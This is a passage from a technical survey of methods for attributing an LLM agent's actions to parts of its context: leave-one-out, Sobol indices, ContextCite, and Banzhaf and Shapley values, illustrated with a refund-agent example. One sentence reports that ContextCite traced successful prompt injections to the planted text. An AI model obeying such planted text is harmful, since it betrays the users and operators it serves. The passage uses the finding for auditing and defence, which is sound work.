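The size of the components can change the attribution scores even when the replacement stays the same. Suppose a policy document states the refund rule in its first sentence and again in its last, and the rule appears nowhere else in the context. Deleting the document cuts the refund probability from 0.90 to 0.05, but deleting either sentence alone leaves it at 0.90. The document therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 0.85, while each sentence gets zero. Conversely, if one sentence encourages refunds and another discourages them equally strongly, deleting the document doesn't change the probability, but deleting either sentence alone does.

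Deleting a single word can substitute one claim for another. Kang and colleagues discuss the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Deleting the word leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a complete sentence that makes the opposite claim. Deleting "not" from a refund policy would do the same. For most audits, a sentence is therefore the smallest component worth deleting. To test a smaller item, such as a date or an amount, an analyst can replace it with a different value.

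The format of an agent's log can also force researchers to remove several components at once. Zhang and colleagues analysed recorded conversations from five models and found that a quarter of the messages with tool calls used at least two different tools. They deleted each of these messages whole, along with all the results, so up to 44 percent of their scores for individual tools may include the effect of another tool.

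Methods that add up scores for individual tokens also tend to give long components high scores. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, divide each component's total by the square root of its length. This raised the correct source's rank with two of the three models they tested and lowered it with the third.

### Probability, log-probability and logit

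An analyst can measure the effect of a context change by how much it shifts the recorded action's probability p, the log of p, or the logit of p, which is log(p / (1 − p)). These three measures can rank the same changes very differently.

| Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million to one in a billion | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
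| 0.90 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 0.999 to 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 4.7 |

Suppose the agent handles a thousand such conversations. In the first row, it will almost certainly issue no refunds either before or after the change. Yet the log-probability falls ten times as much as in the second row, where the agent issues about 450 fewer refunds. In the third row, the number of customers who get no refund rises from about 1 to about 100. The log-probability barely changes, but the logit changes noticeably because it is sensitive to changes near certainty as well as near zero.

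Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit for a different reason. They fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the action score from the mask. A linear surrogate can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are possible for logits but not for probabilities. The logit's sensitivity near certainty is useful for agents too. In 35 of the 53 unaltered lookups that Xu and colleagues examined, the agent gave more than 99 percent of its probability to tools that reread the shop's records. Removing a component that supports such an action may hardly change the probability.

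The scale also affects whether two components appear to interact. Suppose an agent issues a refund with probability 0.80, removing either component halves that to 0.40, and removing both reduces it to 0.20. In log-probability, the separate falls of 0.69 each add up to the joint fall of 1.39, so the components don't appear to interact. In probability, they do appear to interact, because the separate falls are 0.40 each but the joint fall is only 0.60. Since no scale is best for every purpose, an audit that ranks components by log-probability or logit should also give the probabilities, so readers can see whether a large score reflects a change that matters.

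### Long messages and equivalent calls

Tiny probabilities are normal when the action is a long message. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.87, the probability of the exact message is about one in a million, even if the model was certain to write something equivalent. If the average probability per token drops to about 0.81, which could reflect a slight change in phrasing, the probability of the message falls to about one in a billion.

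Both Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues therefore divide by the length of the action. If the action a has n tokens a_1 to a_n, they compute

L(a | H) = (1/n) × [log p(a_1 | H) + log p(a_2 | H, a_1) + … + log p(a_n | H, a_1, …, a_{n−1})]

and score a component C as L(a | H) − L(a | H∖C). Since n is the same in both terms, the division can't change how components rank for a single action. It matters only when an analyst compares or averages scores across actions, as Zhang and colleagues do to decide which tools an agent should keep.

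Length normalisation can also hide the part of an action that matters. Suppose the only uncertain token in a refund call is the tool's name, whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05 when T is deleted. The call's total log-probability falls by 2.89, which is 0.58 per token for a call of 5 tokens but only 0.07 for a call of 40.

It is often better to score only the part of the call the auditor is asking about. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how to score one stretch of an output by computing its probability given the context and the output so far. For a refund, this separates the probability of choosing the refund tool from the probability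 of the amount once the model has chosen that tool. If deleting the order's price lowers the tool's probability from 0.90 to 0.88 and the amount's from 0.95 to 0.10, the log-probability of the whole call falls by 2.27. Almost all of that drop comes from the amount, so the price explains how much the agent refunded but not why it gave a refund.

Differently worded calls can do the same thing, but the probability of the recorded text covers only one wording. Suppose a refund call includes a short written reason. The probability of a refund is 0.90 across all wordings, of which the recorded wording accounts for 0.50. If deleting a style guide lowers the recorded wording to 0.10 but leaves the total at 0.90, its log-probability falls by 1.61 even though the customer is just as likely to get a refund. Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the probability of each of the agent's 17 possible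 actions (one for each tool, plus replying to the customer) and ignoring the rest of the text, but this counts a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund as the same action.

### Sampled actions, graded outcomes and closed models

The analyst can count sampled actions instead when a closed model returns no token probabilities. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports such a test on two closed models. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10.

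Counting actions avoids the problem of wording, provided the analyst has a rule for which calls are equivalent, but it misses small changes. If the refund probability falls from 0.999 to 0.90, the agent will still issue a refund in all of ten runs about a third of the time. The same researchers often report only whether the most common answer changed. By that measure, a fall from 3 refunds in 5 runs to 2 counts as a change, but the larger fall from 5 to 3 does not. Reporting both rates is more informative.

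A graded outcome measures the result of the run instead of the action. *Causal Agent Replay* lets the user supply a function that scores each run between 0 and 1, such as the share of the order's price that the agent paid back. This score treats equivalent calls alike and distinguishes a $5 refund from a $500 one, but it does not show whether the agent paid the same amount through a different tool. The paper recommends computing outcomes by fixed rules where possible, because using a language model as a judge adds noise. Cut-offs can also hide large changes. In its multi-turn tests, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* has a judge rate behaviour from 1 to 10 and counts a change only if the rating moves from 5 or below to above 5, or the reverse. A move from 5 to 6 therefore counts, but a move from 6 to 10 does not.

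Researchers can also study a closed model by computing probabilities with an open one. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues used three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to analyse actions taken by GPT-4.1. They tested the models on 1,041 questions about where some aspect of an action came from, and human reviewers checked the answers. Each question had roughly 40 candidate sources on average, and leave-one-out on the small models ranked the correct one first for 32 to 45 percent of the questions. This is far better than chance, and the small models take little compute to run.

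It is less clear that such a ranking shows what influenced GPT-4.1. In a separate test, the researchers applied their method to actions taken by open models, and some of the stand-ins identified the marked sources better than the acting model did. They take this as support for using a separate model. But if the marked sources were what influenced the acting model, we would expect that model to provide the best evidence about them. The benchmark therefore seems to reward, at least partly, finding text that supports the action rather than text that produced it. The researchers themselves distinguish their traces from causal claims about the acting model's computation. An auditor who needs to know what a closed model responded to still has to sample that model, even though this is slower.

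## Removing one component at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest perturbation experiment. The analyst removes one component from the full context, records the change in the action score, puts the component back and moves on to the next. The score of component i is

LOO(i) = f(1, …, 1, 1, 1, …, 1) − f(1, …, 1, 0, 1, …, 1),

where the zero stands in position i of the mask. Qian and colleagues' probability drop is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, which Liu and colleagues also use.

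In the refund example, the tool output T scores 0.85. The policy documents D1 and D2 both score zero, even though the refund depended on the rule they state. If the shop had only one policy document, that document would also score 0.85. Adding a second copy of the rule cuts the document's score to zero without changing what the agent does.

The method is still popular, partly because it needs only one run for the full context and one for each component. Liu and colleagues call it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance, and anyone can check a score by repeating the run behind it. The analyst doesn't have to fit a surrogate, which might fit badly, or choose a probability distribution over masks. Each altered context also differs from the real one by a single component, so it usually reads more naturally than a context with half its text removed. Faster approximations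 exist for very long contexts.

### The engineers' objection

Engineers call this a one-at-a-time design. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered a geometric argument against it that they hoped would settle the matter. Suppose a model has n inputs that each range from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill an n-dimensional cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point on these paths lies inside the sphere that just touches the faces, and the sphere's share of the cube's volume is

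π^(n/2) / (2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is about half in three dimensions and only 0.25 percent in ten. With twenty inputs, it is about one part in 40 million.

Any finite number of runs covers none of the cube's volume, so the argument, taken literally, would apply equally to any method. The more serious problem is that leave-one-out never removes more than one component at a time, so it can't detect interactions. Each mask is a corner of the cube, and leave-one-out tests only the corner for the full context and the corners next to it. With 20 components, that is 21 of 1,048,576 masks. A random sample of 21 masks would be just as small, but it would include masks with several components missing. The table compares the refund agent with an imaginary agent that ignores the policy documents and needs only T.

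| Mask (T, D1, D2) | Visited by leave-one-out? | Refund probability if the agent needs T and a policy document | Refund probability if the agent needs only T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The two agents give identical results on every mask used in leave-one-out, so no analysis of those four runs can tell them apart.

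One extra run with all the components removed provides a partial check. If the components' effects added up, their scores would sum to the difference between the full and the empty context, which is 0.85 here. With a single policy document, T and the document would each score 0.85, and the sum of 1.70 would reveal an interaction. With two documents, the scores are 0.85, 0 and 0, which sum to exactly 0.85, so the check misses the interaction.

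One-at-a-time designs are adequate for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other inputs. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas, published between 2012 and 2017. Only 7 percent of the models were clearly linear, yet about 34 percent of the papers changed one input at a time. Another 41 percent used global methods, and the rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis.

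The share of flawed papers depends on how we count the unclear ones. The 2017 preprint of the review counted 57 papers that clearly changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model, and 125 that were unclear about the method or the model. The flawed share is 20 percent if all the unclear papers were sound, 37 percent if we leave them out, and 65 percent if we count a lack of clarity as a flaw. The figure in the published abstract is 42 percent. We don't know how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong, because the reviewers classified the designs and did not redo the analyses.

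Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the practice persists. One is that it makes results easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. Another is that a model is more likely to crash or misbehave when many inputs change at once. They consider this an advantage of global methods, because a crash can expose a bug. It is less helpful to someone investigating a refund, because an agent's strange behavior after losing most of its context may reveal little about why it acted as it did with the whole context.

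### Auditing one decision

An auditor can reply that most of the million masks don't matter. Engineers vary all the inputs together because they don't know the true values, and any point in the cube might be the real one. The auditor knows exactly what the agent read, and may not care what it would have done with three of its twenty components. Local analysis shows an input's influence for only one configuration of the others, which Scholbeck and colleagues describe as a limitation, but the auditor is investigating that one configuration. Razavi and colleagues accept that local analysis is appropriate "in very specific circumstances", though they add that people use it much more broadly.

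Removing one component at a time gives the right answer when the question is about a single component and everything else stays the same. Suppose the shop is considering withdrawing D1 and wants to know whether that alone would have prevented the refund. It would not have, so D1's score of zero is correct, and testing other masks wouldn't improve it. T's high score is equally reliable if the probability fell because T's information was missing, and not because the gap it left disrupted the model's processing.

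Leave-one-out also works well when effects near the full context roughly add up, because the analyst can then predict the effect of removing several components together. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with several paragraphs of text. They found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a whole paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. This is encouraging, but a correlation over many paragraphs can be that high even if a few contain sentences that repeat each other. The test also doesn't cover repetition between paragraphs, which is the problem with D1 and D2.

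The reply fails when the auditor treats a score of zero as evidence that a component played no part. Removing both policy documents together would have revealed their effect. That mask is only two removals away from the real context, so an auditor who cares about the neighbourhood of that context has good reason to test it. Testing every pair of 20 components takes another 190 runs, which may be practical. But if three documents state the rule, the auditor has to remove all three together, and there are 1,140 possible triples. Whether leave-one-out is good enough depends largely on how often real contexts contain the same information more than once.

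### Facts that appear in several places

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in long PDF documents, such as financial reports and academic papers. One benchmark question is about the peak percentage of voters who thought an election had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The benchmark's annotators had marked a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92 percent, but the figure also appears in the text on page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

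Of the 154 test questions to which the analysis applied, 19.5 percent had at least one such copy outside the marked source. A language model did the labelling, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this suggests a true rate of 30 to 33 percent, but the correction rests on only 15 questions. In a somewhat larger sample, copies were most common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) and least common in tutorial slides (1 of 24).

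To see how copies affect attribution, the researchers gave four models six pages for each question. The pages always included the marked source and its copy, if there was one. Three models saw images of the pages, in which grey boxes covered either the marked source, every known instance of the fact, or random lines with the same total area. The fourth read the text, with a mask token in place of the hidden lines. The researchers also included control questions, whose facts seemed to appear only once. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly when nothing was hidden.

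| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct with the marked source hidden | Still correct with every instance hidden | Correct with the source hidden, but wrong with every instance hidden | Controls still correct with the source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
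| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

For 41 to 56 percent of the questions with a copy, hiding only the marked source would make it look as if that source didn't matter, even though the model stopped giving the answer once every instance was hidden. Hiding random lines changed only 4 to 10 percent of the answers, so the effect wasn't just due to missing text.

The samples are small. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 55 percent is 16 questions out of 29, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 75 percent. The researchers had decided in advance to count the masking as valid only if at most 20 percent of the controls survived it, excluding controls that a model could answer without the document. InternVL3 narrowly exceeded this limit, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 28 percent. In most of the surviving controls, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the pages. This error would make the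 main result too low, because an answer that survives both kinds of masking doesn't count as a missed dependence.

The experiment included a copy by design, so these percentages don't apply to documents in general. But copies often reach a model in practice. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a keyword search by Yuan and colleagues returned both the marked page and a copy in the top five results.

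Their remedy is to find the copies first and hide them all together. A model reads the passage under test and writes down the fact it contributes. A search then collects other passages that might state the same fact, and the model checks each one. Hiding these copies as well reduced the share of answers that survived from 76 to 86 percent down to 32 to 38 percent in the three models compared. This closed 78 percent of the gap between hiding the passage alone and hiding every annotated copy. Across whole documents, the detector found 55 percent of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it flagged were false alarms. Hiding every passage that contained the same number or phrase removed the answers at least as effectively, but it hid three times the area and disturbed more of the controls.

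An auditor could use the same approach to find every statement of the refund rule and delete them as one component. This would show that the refund depended on the rule, but not which copy the agent used. It would also miss cases where either of two different reasons is enough for the refund. Suppose one policy allows refunds for delays, another allows them for long-standing customers, and this customer qualifies under both. A search for statements of the same fact wouldn't group the two policies, and the agent would still give the refund if only one were removed.

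Repetition can also distort the benchmarks for judging attribution methods. DocAttriBench identified the correct source for each answer by masking one page element at a time, and filtered out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that the benchmark kept 78 of 115 questions without copies but only 11 of 30 with them. They did not have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the copies were the reason. If the copies were the reason, a benchmark built this way contains too few of the cases in which leave-one-out does worst.

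Methods that remove many components at once have a milder form of the problem. The researchers ran Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, which fits a surrogate to random masks, on the text model. When there was a copy, the marked passage received about a third of its score in the controls, while all the instances together received about as much as a single source normally would. The method divided the credit among the copies, so each looked less important than the fact they all contained.

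### A score that discounts repetition

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, approach repetition from the opposite direction. Their concern is that an instruction repeated five times might receive five times the credit, although the repetitions add no information. They propose a method called RISE, which scores a component C by its conditional mutual information with the output Y, given the rest of the context R:

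I(C; Y | R) = the average of log [ p(Y | C, R) / p(Y | R) ].

This measures how much C helps to predict the output, given the rest of the context. RISE then divides each component's value by the total so that the scores add up to one.

The average covers many contexts and outputs. For a single recorded context and action, the quantity being averaged is the drop in log-probability from removing C, if the analyst estimates p(Y | R) by deleting C. RISE is therefore closely related to leave-one-out and has the same weakness with redundant components. Sengupta and colleagues state that two exact duplicates both score zero, which they consider correct because neither adds anything to the other. In the refund example, T would get all the credit and the policy documents none.

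This result conflicts with other parts of the paper's case for the method. In one example, two people tell a traveller to turn left and the traveller does. The paper argues that the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none, but the formula treats them identically and gives both zero. The paper also states that adding a redundant component leaves the scores of the original ones unchanged. That can't be true of copies, because D1's score is positive when it is the only policy document and drops to zero when D2 is added.

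The experiments don't show a clear advantage over leave-one-out either. In one test, which used 30 examples and the early language model GPT-2, the two methods had identical results on both measures, down to the standard deviations. In another, the researchers repeated, reworded or reordered parts of the prompt to measure how stable the ranking of components was. RISE scored 0.31, where 1 means an identical ranking, compared with 0.68 for a method based on the model's attention weights and 0.81 for a perturbation method. On a measure of how much credit was split between duplicates, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.50, better than the perturbation method's 0.73 but worse than attention's 0.29. Sengupta and colleagues argue that a method that moves credit away from copies can be expected to be less stable. But elsewhere they report much better figures for RISE, with stability of about 0.7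 and splitting of 0.10 or less, and don't explain the difference.

A score of zero from either method means that the agent didn't need the component while the others were still there. Someone shortening the agent's prompt could safely delete D1 or D2 on this evidence, but not both. An analyst can avoid deleting both by removing components in turn and leaving each one out only if the refund is still likely without it. The refund is still likely without D1, so D1 stays out. Removing D2 as well cuts the probability to 0.05, so the analyst restores it, and the same happens with T. The remaining components, T and D2, are together enough for the refund, and each is needed alongside the other, as Beckers's definition of a cause requires.

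For 20 components, this procedure takes 21 runs, the same number as leave-one-out. The analyst has to decide how low the probability must fall before the action counts as lost. One pass is guaranteed to remove every unnecessary component only if adding text never makes the action less likely. The result also depends on the order of removal. If the analyst had started with D2, the result would have been T and D1.

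## Interaction effects

Leave-one-out gave both policy documents a score of zero because the agent could find the refund rule in either one. Runs that remove several components at once can reveal this redundancy, but the analyst then needs a way to divide the results among the components. Engineers usually divide the variance of the action score, while game theorists divide the score itself. When each component is either present or absent, both approaches use the same underlying numbers.

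### Dividing the variance

Suppose the analyst draws masks at random, keeping each component with probability one half, independently of the others. The action score f then varies from mask to mask. Hoeffding's decomposition, which Sobol' built on, writes it as a constant plus a term for each component, each pair, each triple and so on:

f(v) = f_0 + Σ f_i(v_i) + Σ f_ij(v_i, v_j) + … + f_12…d(v_1, …, v_d),

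where v_i is one if component i stays and zero if it goes. The analyst builds the terms in order of size:

- f_0 is the average of f over all masks.
- f_i(v_i) = E[f | v_i] − f_0 is how far that average moves once we know the state of component i.
- f_ij(v_i, v_j) = E[f | v_i, v_j] − f_0 − f_i − f_j is what remains of the pair's joint effect after we subtract the two separate ones.

Larger groups follow the same pattern. There are many ways to split a function into such terms, but only one in which every term averages to zero over each of its own inputs. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Damblin and Ghione, 2021) states this condition before applying the method to a computer model from the nuclear industry. The condition also makes the terms uncorrelated, because any two different terms differ in at least one input, and averaging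 their product over that input gives zero. The variances of the terms therefore add up to the variance of f.

Dividing each term's variance by the total gives the Sobol indices, which sum to one. A component's main effect is the index of its own term:

S_i = Var(E[f | v_i]) / Var(f).

Its total effect is the sum of the indices of every term that includes it. This equals the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we know the state of every other component:

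S_Ti = E[Var(f | all components except i)] / Var(f).

In the refund example, the refund probability averages 0.369 over the eight masks. The average is 0.688 with the tool output T and 0.05 without it, so T's term is plus or minus 0.319. The average is 0.475 with document D1 and 0.263 without it, so D1's term is plus or minus 0.106. Each remaining term also takes only two values.

| Term | Size (plus or minus) | Share of the variance |
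|---|---|---|
| T | 0.319 | 9/15 |
| D1 | 0.106 | 1/15 |
| D2 | 0.106 | 1/15 |
| T with D1 | 0.106 | 1/15 |
| T with D2 | 0.106 | 1/15 |
| D1 with D2 | 0.106 | 1/15 |
| T with D1 and D2 | 0.106 | 1/15 |

The main effects are 9/15 for T and 1/15 for each document, and the four interactions account for the other 4/15. T's total effect is 12/15 and each document's is 4/15. The total effects add up to more than one because each interaction counts toward the total effect of every component in it.

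### Ranking causes and ignoring components

Engineers use the main effect to rank inputs. An input's main effect is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if they fixed that input alone. By this measure, T is nine times as important as either document. To decide whether they can ignore an input, they use the total effect. They can't ignore D1, even though its main effect is only 7 percent, because its total effect is 27 percent. The total effect is larger because the refund depends entirely on D1 whenever T is present and D2 is missing.

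If the analyst ignores several components, the share of the variance lost is at most the sum of their total effects, because that sum includes every interaction they take part in at least once. Adding leave-one-out scores gives no such upper limit. For the two documents, the total effects add up to 8/15, and the actual share lost is 6/15.

A small total effect can still mislead an auditor, because it is an average over masks. Suppose five documents state the refund rule instead of two. Each has a total effect of 3 percent, and all five together account for only 6 percent of the variance, because a random mask removes all five once in 32 draws. But removing all five from the full context cuts the refund probability from 0.90 to 0.05.

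Ranking by main effect can miss parts of the context that matter only in combination. Suppose an agent acts only if exactly one of two notes is in its context, and each note is independently included half the time. Whether or not one note is present, the agent acts half the time, so both main effects are zero, while both total effects are one. A list of everything that influenced an action should therefore probably use total effects. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène et al., 2021) uses them to explain image classifiers, with masks that fade out regions of a picture. A large gap between a region's total and main effects shows that its influence depends on other regions.

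### Sobol indices as squared Fourier coefficients

For on/off components, every term in the decomposition is one number multiplied by a plus or minus sign. To see this, replace each v_i with s_i = 2v_i − 1, which is +1 if the component stays and −1 if it goes. For a set S of components, let χ_S be the product of their signs. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, use these products as building blocks for any function of on/off inputs:

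f = Σ c_S χ_S, where c_S is the average of f × χ_S over all masks.

The numbers c_S are the Fourier coefficients of f. When masks keep each component with probability one half, each s_i is +1 and −1 equally often, so χ_S averages to zero over any component in S. The term c_S χ_S therefore meets the condition that makes Hoeffding's decomposition unique, and must be the decomposition's term for S. Since χ_S squared is always one, the variance of this term is c_S². Hence

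Sobol index of S = c_S² / Var(f).

Writing t, d1 and d2 for the signs of the three components, the refund probability is

f = 0.369 + 0.319 t + 0.106 × (d1 + d2 + t·d1 + t·d2 − d1·d2 − t·d1·d2).

The variance is 0.169, and 0.319² / 0.169 gives T's index of 0.60.

Sobol indices lose the signs of the formula's coefficients. The coefficient of t·d1 is positive because T and D1 are synergistic, meaning each has more effect when the other is present. The coefficient of d1·d2 is negative because the documents are redundant. Squaring removes the signs, and both Sobol indices are 1/15, so an analyst who reports only these indices can show that components interact, but not how. Reporting the signs as well takes no extra work. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX search for the few large interactions without measuring every mask.

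### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a different route with ContextCite. They fit a linear surrogate to a small number of random masks, in five steps:

1. Split the context into d components, usually sentences.
2. Draw n masks at random, giving each component an even chance of staying.
3. For each mask, compute the probability of the original response and convert it to a logit.
4. Fit the surrogate b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d, choosing the constant and weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values.
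5. Report the weights as attribution scores.

The LASSO penalty sets many small weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, most of the surrogate's weight was on two of them. The measured logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

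The researchers then tested the method on two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, whose contexts averaged 32 to 166 sentences. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores ranked the effects of new random masks. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and textual similarity. It ranked the effects of new masks less accurately on a benchmark where the components were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or because a statement depends on more individual words than sentences.

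ContextCite also ranked the planted text first in more than 95 percent of successful prompt injections, although two of the test sets contained only about 20 examples each. In one apparent failure, a model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right.

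### The limit on additive surrogates

A linear surrogate adds up one contribution per component, so it has no way to represent an interaction. The decomposition shows exactly how much this costs. The surrogate consists of a constant and single-component terms, and the interaction terms of f are uncorrelated with all of these. Whatever weights the analyst chooses, the interactions remain in the error. The share of the variance that an additive surrogate explains over all masks therefore satisfies

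R² ≤ S_1 + S_2 + … + S_d,

and the best surrogate reaches this limit. For the refund it is 9/15 + 1/15 + 1/15 = 11/15, or 73 percent. More runs can bring the weights closer to their best values, but can't raise the limit.

The best additive surrogate for the refund probability has weights of 0.64 for T and 0.21 for each document. The table compares its predictions with the true values.

| Mask (T, D1, D2) | True refund probability | Surrogate's prediction |
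|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | −0.16 |

The surrogate overstates the effect of removing one document and understates the effect of removing both. An auditor who relied on it would expect the probability of a refund to stay near 50% without any refund policy in the context. Fitting the surrogate to logits would avoid the impossible negative probability, but the limit would still be 11/15, because the refund probability takes only two values and changing the scale only changes the distance between them.

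The surrogate does rank all three masks that lead to a refund above the five that don't. A test based on rankings, like the second of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' two tests, can therefore give a good result even when interactions account for a quarter of the variance. They acknowledge that linearity may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the surrogate on masks left out of the fit. That check should cover the size of the errors as well as the ranking, and include masks that remove likely duplicates together.

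### The probability of keeping a component

The results so far depend on keeping each component with probability one half. If that probability is q instead, a document's average effect on the refund probability is 0.85 × q × (1 − q), because the document matters only when T is present and the other document is missing.

| Probability of keeping each component | Average effect of T | Average effect of each document | Variance explained by the best additive surrogate |
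|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 99% |

As q approaches one, the averages approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.85 and zero. The additive surrogate also fits better, but its weights become less informative about the documents. A good fit shows only that interactions matter little for the masks the analyst tends to draw, and those masks rarely remove both documents when q is near one.

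Even the type of interaction can change with q. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives the example of a vote among three players that needs a majority of two. If the third player is usually in favour, either of the other two is enough, so they are redundant. If the third is usually against, both are necessary, so they are synergistic. At q = 0.5 the two cases cancel, and the average interaction between any pair is zero. The same applies to an agent that issues a refund when at least two of three documents recommend it.

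A high q keeps the contexts close to the one the agent actually read, which makes them more realistic and more relevant to an audit, but a low q more often removes duplicates together. With 20 components and q = 0.5, only about one mask in 5,000 keeps 18 or more of them, so ContextCite's surrogate is fitted almost entirely to contexts with many components missing. LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, gives more weight to inputs close to the original. ContextCite weights all masks equally because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a surrogate fitted this way was often accurate. An analyst with enough compute should try two values of q. If a component's score rises sharply when more of the context is missing, something else in the full context probably duplicates it.

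### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists treat the components as players who jointly produce the action score. The Banzhaf value of component i is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other d − 1 components:

B_i = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [f(S with i) − f(S without i)].

These are the average effects in the first row of the table above, 0.64 for T and 0.21 for each document. Marichal and Mathonet explain that earlier mathematicians proved that the Banzhaf values are the weights of the best linear surrogate when every mask counts equally. ContextCite's scores therefore estimate Banzhaf values on the logit scale, apart from shrinkage from the LASSO penalty. For other values of q, the weights of the best surrogate are what Marichal and Mathonet call weighted Banzhaf values.

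The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, instead averages each component's contribution over all the orders in which the components can be added one at a time. A component's contribution in a given order is the change in f when it is added. The table shows which component gets credit for the refund in each of the six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Component that raises the probability by 0.85 |
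|---|---|
| T, D1, D2 | D1 |
| T, D2, D1 | D2 |
| D1, T, D2 | T |
| D2, T, D1 | T |
| D1, D2, T | T |
| D2, D1, T | T |

T gets the credit in four of the six orders and each document gets it in one, so the Shapley values are 0.57 for T and 0.14 for each document. Averaging the weighted Banzhaf values over every q from zero to one gives the same numbers.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, make the case for Shapley values. They want AI search engines to pay publishers according to how much each source contributed to an answer. Four requirements seem reasonable for such payments:

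- The scores add up to the full effect of having all the components instead of none.
- Components that make the same difference to every subset of the others get equal scores.
- A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If the quantity being measured is a sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. For the refund, its Shapley values add up to 0.85, the difference between the full and the empty context. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.06.

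The first requirement is essential for dividing money, since a search engine can't pay out more than its budget, but it is less clear why an audit needs it. An auditor wants to know which changes to the context would have prevented the refund, and those answers don't have to add up. The Banzhaf value also meets the other three requirements, so they don't favour Shapley values over ContextCite's approach.

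Copies reduce Banzhaf values faster than Shapley values. If ten documents state the refund rule, each has a Shapley value of 0.008 and a Banzhaf value of 0.0008. ContextCite's penalty would probably shrink the Banzhaf value to zero, and the refund would then seem to an auditor to depend on no policy. Shapley values fall more slowly because they give as much weight to nearly empty contexts as to half-full ones, and a copy is more likely to be the only one present in a nearly empty context.

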